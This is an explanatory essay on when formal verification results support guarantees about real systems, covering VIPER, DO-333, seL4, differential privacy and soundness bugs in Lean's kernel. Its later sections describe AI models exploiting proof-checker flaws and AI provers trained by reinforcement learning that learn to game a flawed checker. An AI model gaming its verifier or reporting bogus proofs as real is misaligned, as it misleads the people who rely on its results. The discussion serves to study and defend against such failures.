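# When does a formal result count as a guarantee about a deployed system?

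## What is the difference between a theorem about a system and a guarantee about it?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or controller has some property. For example, engineers might prove that an operating-system kernel never lets one process read another's memory, or that a lift never moves with its doors open. A test examines one run, while a proof can cover every run, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have proved such properties of kernels, compilers, cryptographic protocols and hardware, and researchers hope to do the same for AI systems. But a proof is about a mathematical object, and the kernel or lift that people depend on is a physical one. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how much we can conclude about the physical object from the proof.

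A formal result is a theorem, or the output of a sound verification tool, about a mathematically described object. (A tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.) The description is the model, and it usually covers the system's surroundings as well as the system, such as the processor that runs a program or the road a car drives on. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. An assumption is a condition that must hold in the world for the theorem to apply to the running system. The artifact is the exact thing that runs, which for ordinary software means the compiled binary and its configuration. An AI system's artifact also includes the network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the software that serves the network.

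Even a very detailed model of a system differs from the system itself. Some proofs cover the compiled binary instruction by instruction, using a formal description of the processor, but Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that even this description is an idealisation. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes the contents of a memory cell without writing to it. Proofs about software ordinarily rest on the assumption that this cannot happen. An attacker can therefore use row-hammer to break a verified system even though the theorem is still true of the model, in which a memory cell changes only when it is written to.

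### A car that brakes

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its sensor detects an obstacle ahead. The brakes act 0.5 s later, and the car then slows at a constant 6 m/s². During the delay it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 m. The car therefore needs 43.3 m to stop, which gives the theorem that it never hits an obstacle that its sensor first detects at that distance or farther.

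Nobody will quarrel with the arithmetic. Before anyone relies on it in an actual car, though, a good deal has to be true:

- The car is doing no more than 20 m/s when the obstacle comes into view.
- Tyres and brakes together deliver at least 6 m/s² for the whole stop, with whatever load the car is carrying and on whatever surface, which a wet road may not allow.
- The half-second is long enough to hold everything that happens in it: the camera's exposure, the detection software, the braking command, the build-up of pressure in the brake lines.
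- The sensor does see the obstacle at 43.3 m or more. A child who steps out from between parked cars 15 m ahead falls outside the theorem altogether.
- The obstacle stands still. An oncoming car uses up the distance from its own side.
- The 43.3 m runs from the front bumper. If the camera sits 1.5 m behind the bumper and the software measures from the camera, the car is still moving at about 4 m/s when it reaches the obstacle.
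- The software in the car brakes when the controller in the model would, and nothing else in the car is pressing the accelerator.

Speed, deceleration and delay appear in the theorem as numbers, so a reader knows to ask about them, but the camera's position doesn't appear at all. The theorem also covers only what is in front of the car, so a driver following too closely may still hit it from behind even if it stops exactly as proved.

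### The transfer rule

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state a rule for getting from a theorem to a guarantee about a real system, such as a car. They needed the rule to survey the assumptions that papers make about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical.

An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of a model m together with the offline materials x that went into its design, such as training data or calibration logs. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable claim about a real system w in its real environment e. An assumption, A, is a condition on all four of these at once, and the authors write the four together as u = (w, e, m, x). With ⊨ for "satisfies", the rule is:

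(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the abstract guarantee holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for the model and the world together, then the operational guarantee holds for the world. In the braking example, m is the pair of distance formulas, and x might be the log of test stops from which an engineer took the 6 m/s² figure. The car itself is w, and the road it is on this morning is e. The abstract guarantee Ĝ is the theorem, and the operational guarantee G is the claim that this car, on this road, will not hit an object its sensor detects 43.3 m ahead.

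A proof can settle whether Ĝ holds, but checking A requires observation: timing the brakes, measuring stops on the surfaces where the car will drive, and finding out where the camera is. Li and colleagues therefore require that an assumption be falsifiable, and they left out of their survey conditions such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. Their example of an assumption that spans all four elements is "no distribution shift", meaning that the data the system meets in use follow the same statistical distribution as the data on which its designers trained and calibrated the model. Some runtime monitors use conformal prediction, which sets error bounds on a network's predictions from past data. If the data in use have drifted away from the past data, the bounds are no longer trustworthy, even though the mathematics behind them is still correct.

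Li and colleagues introduce assumptions as necessary conditions for a guarantee, but in the rule itself they are a sufficient condition, so the failure of one assumption does not imply that the operational guarantee is false. A car that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, and it will still stop short of an obstacle first seen at 60 m. However, the original theorem is no longer a reason to expect this.

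### Requirements and specifications

Some thirty years earlier, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had arrived at a similar formula by starting from what a customer wants. A customer wants something to be true in the world, but a programmer controls only a computer. By Zave's account, their framework matured in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary, repeats the paper's definitions of the framework's three parts. A requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true. Domain knowledge, K, is what is true of the environment with or without the machine. A specification, S, is a wish that programmers can implement directly and that helps bring about the requirement. The formula is K, S ⊢ R, meaning that domain knowledge and specification together entail the requirement. Godfrey, Berry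 and Trefler (2023) teach it as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, used the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile's computer cannot enforce this directly, because it receives no signal when a visitor enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin. It does receive signals when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. So Jackson and Zave looked for facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the computer does. One is that pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. Another is that, as long as the computer alternates unlocking and locking signals, a visitor can push only after an unlocking signal and before the next locking one. They did not describe what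 the mechanism does when the signals fail to alternate, because they did not know. Given these facts, entries cannot outnumber pushes, so the computer can meet the requirement by using the lock to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. If someone vaults the barrier without paying, the program still meets its specification, but the domain knowledge that pushes and entries alternate was false, so entries can exceed payments.

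Zave and Jackson would count the car's tyres and brakes as part of the environment and only the onboard computer as the machine. S might be that the computer commands full braking as soon as the sensor reports an obstacle, K includes the 6 m/s² figure, and R is that there is no collision. Li and colleagues' single term A covers what are two separate questions here, whether K is true and whether the computer satisfies S. Zave and Jackson also state the customer's wish separately, as R, so their scheme allows for a team that proves its program satisfies S but has chosen the wrong S. Li and colleagues' newer rule, unlike theirs, explicitly includes the model, and so allows for the possibility that the model doesn't match the system.

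### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (*Communications of the ACM*, September 1988) that the term "program verification" confuses algorithms with programs running on computers. In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a computer's memory is part of a causal system, whose behavior they can learn only from experience and so with some uncertainty. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

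His main target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field. Hoare had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science because we can, in principle, deduce every consequence of executing a program from its text.

In the March 1989 issue, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he was attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field had published a claim to absolute certainty about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied in the same issue that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had published that idea, though not in those words. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot be applied to causal systems, from relative verification, which can be applied to them but is not conclusive. He denied having called verification useless and said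 he objected to people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

Other replies addressed Fetzer's argument itself. The logician Jon Barwise collected several of them in a column for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young held that the gap between a physical logic gate and the Boolean function that describes it is too small to matter, and that denying any connection between the two means denying that physics is possible. They saw program verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell criticized both sides, saying that verifiers had oversold verification and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will run correctly for an explanation of why it must.

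Barwise thought the defenders conceded too much by retreating to empirical science. He argued that verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model and apply to the world only as far as the model fits, just as theorems about planetary orbits do. He called forgetting the difference between the model and the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. Computers are relatively easy to model because people built them and know how they work, but their surroundings are harder. He observed that many of the "bugs" in released programs are situations the designers failed to foresee, and that modeling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modeling a program's users.

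The mathematician Richard Dudley, a reader of the column, wrote in to say that Barwise had misquoted Hoare, whose original sentence included the phrase "in any given environment" when describing the consequences of executing a program. Although the phrase sounds like a concession to Fetzer, Barwise replied that it settles nothing, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare was right if it means the description, and Fetzer was right if it means the surroundings.

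John McCarthy, a pioneer of both AI and program verification, came to much the same view in a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He imagined a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether its outputs are correctly related to its inputs is a purely mathematical question. But safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, pilots obeying instructions, and there being no aircraft that aren't using the system, so safety becomes a mathematical question only within a theory that covers all of these.

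Fetzer was right that no proof can by itself establish how a physical machine will behave, and hardly anyone in the exchange denied it. People still disagree about whether he had a real opponent. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, maintains that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. But McCarthy had given the elimination of testing on individual cases as the goal of the field, in the same draft in which he listed faulty machines, manuals, compilers and proof checkers among the things that could still go wrong. So the view Fetzer attacked did exist, at least as an aspiration. Fetzer later insisted online that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

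A result that comes with conditions can still be valuable, because testing comes with conditions too, and they are usually worse. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with fuzzing, in which engineers run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures. The assurance from fuzzing depends on the program never reaching a state in use that it didn't reach in testing, which is very unlikely for any sizeable program. A proof depends on a list of assumptions that people can examine one at a time. Gerwin Klein, who worked on the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, told a non-specialist audience that the proof ruled out 7,500 lines of C code as a way in, so an attacker would have to look among the assumptions. The team still tests the kernel. Paulson, citing Klein, reports that the tests target code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, timing, and whether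 the verified interface is the one people intended.

A formal result is valuable because it reduces doubt about a system to doubt about a smaller set of assumptions, but it is worth little if nobody then checks those assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Non-experts cannot check them, and experts cannot either if nobody has written them down.

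### Four tests

Before asking how a theorem applies to the world, we need to check that someone has proved it and that what they proved matches what people claim. Four tests then determine whether the theorem supports a guarantee about a deployed system.

- The people who make the claim have stated its assumptions, in a form that someone else can check.
- The proof covers the artifact that runs, or a documented chain of reasoning connects the object of the proof to that artifact.
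- Someone has checked the specification against what people wanted, which no proof against that same specification can do.
- It is known how much of the guarantee survives when an assumption fails, and by how large a failure.

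## Who has proposed tests for such claims, and what do they ask?

Several published tests for formal results come from people who had seen such results overstated. A well-documented case is VIPER, a British microprocessor that its makers and sellers advertised in the 1980s as mathematically proved.

### The VIPER microprocessor

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER (the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory. They meant it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. They kept the design simple enough to reason about and made the chip halt whenever it detected an error. They also described it at four levels, each more concrete than the one before, and planned to show that each level correctly implements the level above:

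- The top level states what each instruction does to the memory and to the registers that a programmer can see.
- The major-state level breaks each instruction into a sequence of steps.
- The block level shows the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
- The gate level gives the logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chip's masks.

In 1987 Cullyer and Pygott wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that VIPER's gate-level designs conform to its top-level specification. They made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996), but the advertisements and the press left this out. Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold VIPER's software tools under licence, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the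 mathematically perfect chip". As late as 1989, Kershaw wrote in *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* that a complete chain of proof connected the gate-level designs to the functional specification.

The laboratory had hired Avra Cohn's group at Cambridge to do the upper part of the proof by machine. Cullyer had already shown by hand, in three weeks, that the major-state level implements the top level. Cohn's mechanized proof of the same link took six months and more than a million inference steps, and it exposed errors that he had missed. For example, the major-state description checked the previous instruction for legality instead of the one just fetched. The chips didn't have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, found this lucky but also worrying, because if mistakes in the verified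 description don't reach the chip, it is unclear how much protection a correct description gives.

Her finished proof also did not verify the arithmetic unit. It used the same formal expression for the unit at both levels and never evaluated it, so the proof would have succeeded whatever the unit computed. She then worked out what each instruction does at the block level, in a partial proof of more than seven million steps, but stopped before proving that the results match the top level. The designers looked over her results and found no obvious errors.

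There was no formal proof below the block level. Pygott had compared the gate-level design with the block level by simulating more than 6,000 input patterns. In the NASA-commissioned *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) pointed out that nobody had proved that these patterns cover every case. Pygott had also had to simulate the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight separate 4-bit slices, and the team had translated the block-level description by hand from one language to another. Even a complete chain of proof would not have covered what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, because the top-level specification didn't mention either, although halting when the memory fails to respond was one of VIPER's safety features.

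Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been extensively simulated and informally checked, but not formally verified. In a foreword to their report, Kershaw agreed that more work remained. He also conceded, citing Fetzer, that a claim to have proved any physical device is not strictly justified.

VIPER had sold poorly, and in 1990 its first commercial user, an Australian railway-signalling firm, threatened to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip* (1990), a press report that Randell circulated. In January 1991, by MacKenzie's account, Charter took the ministry to the High Court. Nobody had found a bug in the chips, but one of Charter's complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER as proved. The ministry fought the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts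 as a proof. When an MP asked that June about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament.

Martyn Thomas, who headed the software firm Praxis, defended VIPER after the case collapsed. He argued that if only fully formal derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven. Some of VIPER's informal links might count as proof by his looser standard. But someone who reads "proof" in an advertisement can't tell which standard the seller is using.

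Cohn had already suggested that anyone who calls a system verified should say which features the proof leaves out, how concrete its models are, and what it assumes about starting conditions and normal operation. She did not think anyone could rigorously check a specification against a designer's intentions, but she thought designers might catch mistakes if they could read it. She had made one herself, swapping two line names in her first formal version of VIPER's block diagram, and had derived plausible-looking results from it before she noticed.

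### Aviation: DO-333

Cohn's rules would make claims more honest, but a regulator also has to decide whether to accept a proof as evidence. Aviation authorities approve airborne software mainly under a standard called DO-178C, which lists objectives for developers to meet. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts those objectives for developers who use proofs. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In 2010, while the supplement was still a draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out what the drafting group had in mind:

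- The analysis method must be sound.
- The developer should verify every assumption that the analysis makes about the software system.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proved properties still hold of the object code, which is what the processor executes.
- Someone must check that each formal requirement is a conservative version of the informal one, so that software that meets the formal version also meets the original.
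- The developer should show that the set of requirements is complete: every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified input conditions.

The last condition makes up for a check that developers lose when they replace tests with proofs. Testers measure how much of the code their tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. A proof covers every execution, but only for the written requirements, so it doesn't reveal missing requirements or useless code. Developers who can't show that the requirements are complete must go back to measuring test coverage.

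Brown and colleagues also say that testing the object code will always be mandatory, although proofs can replace tests for some properties, such as a program's maximum running time. Their condition on object code addresses the sort of gap that VIPER had between its verified descriptions and its gates. The check on formal requirements is more limited because the high-level software requirements come from an earlier system-design process. A reviewer can confirm that the formal text matches the written requirement even when the written requirement is wrong.

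### Common Criteria and deep specification

Governments that buy secure computer systems have their own schemes. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, whose highest class, MacKenzie notes, required a mathematical proof that a system's design conforms to a formal model of security. The Common Criteria, an international standard, later took over this role. Its top level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design and testing, as Murray and van Oorschot mention. The developer writes a formal specification and a formal design and proves that they correspond. A product can reach this level without a proof that its source code matches the design, because the developer only has to provide a mapping between the two for evaluators to examine.

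Developers seeking a certificate must also list their assumptions about where the product will run, for instance that its administrators are trained and trustworthy. The assessors take these assumptions to be true during the evaluation, and the buyer is responsible for making sure that they are.

Andrew Appel and colleagues (2017), in *Position paper: the science of deep specification*, were interested in large systems built from components that different teams have verified. They proposed that a specification should be:

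- rich, in that it describes a component's behavior in detail
- formal, in that it uses mathematical notation with a precise meaning, which software tools can process
- live, in that machine-checked proofs connect it to the code
- two-sided, in that it is connected both to the code that implements it and to the programs that rely on it.

A live specification narrows the gap that EAL7 leaves between design and code. A two-sided one gives some protection against specifying the wrong thing, because people trying to prove something about their own program will get stuck if the component's specification omits what they need. VIPER shows how this could work. Its top-level specification described addition as an operation on strings of bits and never related those strings to signed integers. Brock and Hunt imagined a programmer trying to prove that a VIPER program computes the sum of two integers,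 and found that the specification didn't provide what the proof needed. This method reveals only the omissions that matter to somebody's proof. If the people who write the component and the people who write programs that use it share a misunderstanding, all their proofs may still succeed.

### Reading the fine print

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by whether a system's operator can make them hold. Environmental assumptions are about configuration, which the operator controls. For example, a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted information flows requires the operator to disable interrupts from devices. The operator can't ensure that the other two kinds hold: attack-model expectations, which are about what an adversary can do, and domain hypotheses, which are about things like the hardware behaving as its manual describes. This separation also makes it easier to notice when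 researchers have made a proof work by assuming a weaker attacker.

Even careful authors can miss an assumption or misjudge how soon it will matter. When the seL4 team published the information-flow proof, they warned that it might not detect a leak through a part of the processor that the kernel never reads, and gave a faulty port to new hardware as an example. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the platform for which they had verified the kernel. When switching between programs, the kernel failed to clear a piece of processor state that one program could use to signal to the other. The proof had missed the leak because the team's model of the hardware didn't include that state. The team then used proofs about a fuller model of the processor to search for similar leaks.

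Researchers sometimes change a system to make proofs easier, but the theorem may then not apply to the version people use. Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so they could analyze its two phases separately. Murray and van Oorschot call a proof about a protocol that nobody has implemented a "dangling proof", a term they credit to Virgil Gligor. They would extend the term to proofs whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

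A theorem and its assumptions can be hard to check even when they are published. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

Murray and van Oorschot also ask how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions is false. They think it naive to expect every assumption to hold for a large system. For example, the information-flow theorem assumes that interrupts are off, so it doesn't apply if an operator leaves them on, even if the operator cares only about keeping programs out of each other's memory. A weaker theorem covering this case may well be true, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it. They leave open whether anyone can measure the value that remains when an assumption fails.

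### A guarantee with a number in it

Differential privacy promises that the result of a data analysis will be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data are included. Formally, if M is the analysis and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, then for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means a stronger promise. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for evaluating such promises, Special Publication 800-226. Under these guidelines, evaluators should check ε and the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one person's data. A company that protects each purchase separately promises much less than one that protects a customer's whole history. Evaluators should also check who sees the raw data and whether the software carries out the algorithm correctly, since rounding errors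 in computer arithmetic can reveal information that the ideal algorithm would hide.

Differential privacy also has a formula for what happens when one common assumption fails. Suppose the designer assumes that each person contributes one record, but somebody contributes k of them. That person is still protected, but more weakly, with kε in place of ε. If ε is 0.1 and k is 10, removing the person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7, where the designer had promised at most 1.1. No comparable formula exists for a programming error, which may leave the person with no protection.

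### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Assumptions stated and checkable | Proof reaches the artifact | Specification checked | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn | Yes | Partly: claims must give the level of the models | Partly: designers should read it | Omitted |
| RTCA's DO-333 | Yes | Yes, down to object code | Yes, against written requirements | Omitted |
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Partly: stated, then taken as true | Partly: proof covers the design | Partly: against a list of threats | Omitted |
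| Appel and colleagues | Partly: where another component's proof establishes them | Yes, by machine-checked proof | Partly: through proofs about programs that rely on it | Omitted |
| Murray and van Oorschot | Yes | Partly: warning about dangling proofs | Partly: warning that users expect more than the theorem | Open question |
| NIST SP 800-226 | Yes | Partly: scrutiny of the software | Yes, through ε and the unit of privacy | Partly: for assumptions that affect ε |

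The proposals most often leave out a test for degradation, meaning how much of a guarantee still holds when an assumption is false. Four of the six omit it, and Murray and van Oorschot raise the question without offering a method. One reason is that most theorems about software imply nothing once an assumption is false. Learning more requires proving a different theorem in which the size of the violation appears as a quantity, as k does in differential privacy. DO-178 calls for testing how software responds to abnormal inputs, which may reveal something about degradation but doesn't show a developer how much of a proven result still holds.

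Later proposals partly overlap with earlier ones. Nadim Kobeissi's types of boundary failure concern whether a proof covers the code that runs. "Guaranteed safe AI" has three components: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

### All or nothing, or credit for each part?

One possible objection is that no deployed system would pass all four tests, so applying them strictly would mean rejecting every formal guarantee. Even seL4 would fail, because the project says that some configurations of the kernel lack some of the proofs and that every proof has assumptions. Even in verified configurations, developers have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover, including the code that starts the machine. Yet the project also reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since the team completed that proof in 2009.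 These figures are the project's own, but if they are even roughly right, a rule that puts seL4 in the same category as unverified software discards useful information.

Aviation authorities give credit for formal evidence objective by objective, so a developer can prove some requirements and test or review the rest. Joyce, in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the standard for such evidence as "at least as good as" the conventional approach. Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, illustrated this by applying theorem proving, model checking (an automated search through every behavior of a model) and abstract interpretation (an approximation that includes everything a program can do) to a flight guidance system. They described the evidence each method could contribute toward particular objectives, and said that the three studies together did not amount to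 a complete certification.

Developers do not always agree on what earns credit. A writer in Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, calls the lack of consensus on how to apply DO-333 a major obstacle to the use of proofs in avionics. In 2020 the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an RTCA and EUROCAE user group, was still answering basic questions about DO-333. Its *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explained that developers who use proofs on object code must meet the same objectives for the code itself, plus one for checking the verification.

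Giving credit this way answers the objection, but it doesn't let developers pick whichever tests are convenient, because they still have to meet every other objective by some means. Within a single objective, failing one test often means getting no credit for the others. A proof about source code doesn't count toward the objectives for object code until the developer shows that the compiler preserved what was proved. Similarly, Cohn's first proof deserved credit for the link between VIPER's top two levels, but Charter was marketing a claim about the chip, which required every link to hold.

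## Is the theorem proved, and is it the theorem that was claimed?

The four tests start from a theorem. If its proof contains a mistake, or proves something other than what its authors claim, there is no abstract guarantee to apply to a real system, however carefully people check the assumptions. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. Cohn's group and the seL4 team instead used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most of the recent cases involve Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013.

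### How a proof assistant works

A Lean user writes a statement and can then look for a proof by writing out the steps, running tactics (programs that search for steps automatically) or asking an AI model. Any method must produce a proof term, which is a complete derivation in Lean's underlying logic. A program called the kernel then checks the term. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms.

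Lean's kernel works much like the type checker of a programming language. A type checker rejects a program that supplies one type of value, such as a string of text, where another type, such as a whole number, belongs. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that it has that type.

Mistakes in the search therefore do little harm. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 describe a fault in a tactic called grind, which could treat two spellings of the same number as different numbers. In one case grind built a faulty proof as a result, and the kernel rejected it. Someone who wants to use a theorem needn't trust its author or read its proof, but they do have to trust the kernel and find out what the theorem states and assumes.

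### Gaps and added axioms

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the editor shows two blue check marks beside the theorem, but Lean's manual explains why these aren't conclusive. An author can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean then treats the missing result as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. The check marks still appear if the gap is in an earlier result on which the theorem depends. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and a theorem that relies on them holds only if they are sound.

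In Lean, a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard, and any other needs an explanation. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows the blue check marks beside a bogus proof. The kernel was not at fault, but Lean lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code without checking it. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the firm had found that a compiled function for cutting up strings didn't match its mathematical definition. Such a mismatch yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The list of axioms exposes the problem because it includes an axiom that the compiler can be trusted. This axiom adds the compiler to the proof's trusted base, which is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the result to hold.

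### The same words, a different theorem

The list of axioms doesn't reveal a misleading statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which now means 1 × 0 = 0 and is true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which uses no suspicious axioms, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Nobody would believe that 1 + 0 = 0, but a reader could easily miss a redefinition thousands of lines above a plausible theorem.

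Rute proposed an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a statement somebody else had written. Lean's manual now recommends one, called comparator, for proofs from people who might be trying to cheat. The person who wants the result writes the statement in their own file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can't reach the rest of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then runs the kernel on the export and checks that the proved theorem matches the statement in the file. It can't detect whether that statement expresses what the person meant.

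This comparison is easy for a famous conjecture. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already defined the hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), volunteers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

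A claim about new software has no such existing definition. Its statement may also be long. For example, Pierce needed a week to understand the one for seL4.

The same problem affects the scores that AI developers report for theorem proving. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that scores on two standard problem sets, miniF2F and PutnamBench, mix up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the formal problem is vacuous. For example, if a translator accidentally gives a problem contradictory conditions, an AI model can prove any conclusion from them and score a point.

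### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked "sorry", and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that it depended on no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust.

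Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "False", a statement that by definition has no proof, and reported it to Lean's developers. They explained the cause in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's users can define types that take parameters. When a definition nests one type inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter was not used to build values of the nested type, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the value the author had given it. Ordinary Lean code was protected, because the part of Lean that reads source code catches the error first. To exploit the bug, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

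Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify the name of a structured value's type in expressions that extract one of the value's fields. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, but the version that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and lacked the fix. The proof passed both checkers because the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

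Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its authors had copied this part of the kernel's design.

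The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. They described the bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's logic. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the bug could also get past comparator, then the recommended protection against dishonest proofs. A wider audit followed. The August release notes list twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fixed soundness bugs, which could let through a proof of something false. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, affected people who used comparator without a second checker.

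### AI searches for kernel bugs

Three days before Kumar published his proof, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. That one didn't affect comparator. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more that he had found using the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe all three:

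- The kernel stored its answers about which expressions are equal and combined them, so its answer about one pair could depend on which pairs it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs on this. Nanoda rejects both.
- When deciding whether an expression was a proposition, the kernel answered "no" for some ill-formed expressions that it should have rejected. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.
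- On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow a counter that Lean uses to manage memory, and so corrupt the kernel while it ran. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime software were unaffected.

All three bugs required deliberately constructed input. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 therefore say that they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a team that only checks its own work. So they are little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Paulson noted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic.

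In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. Brossard also considered what such a bug would mean for the certification schemes that accept proofs as evidence, including the Common Criteria and DO-333. A developer who had used an affected version of Lean would have to recheck their proofs on a repaired kernel, which is far less work than proving the theorems again.

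### Why it matters who wrote the proof

Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI model doesn't intend to deceive. Developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many proofs and training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. If the checker has a flaw, the model may find it by chance and then learn to keep using it.

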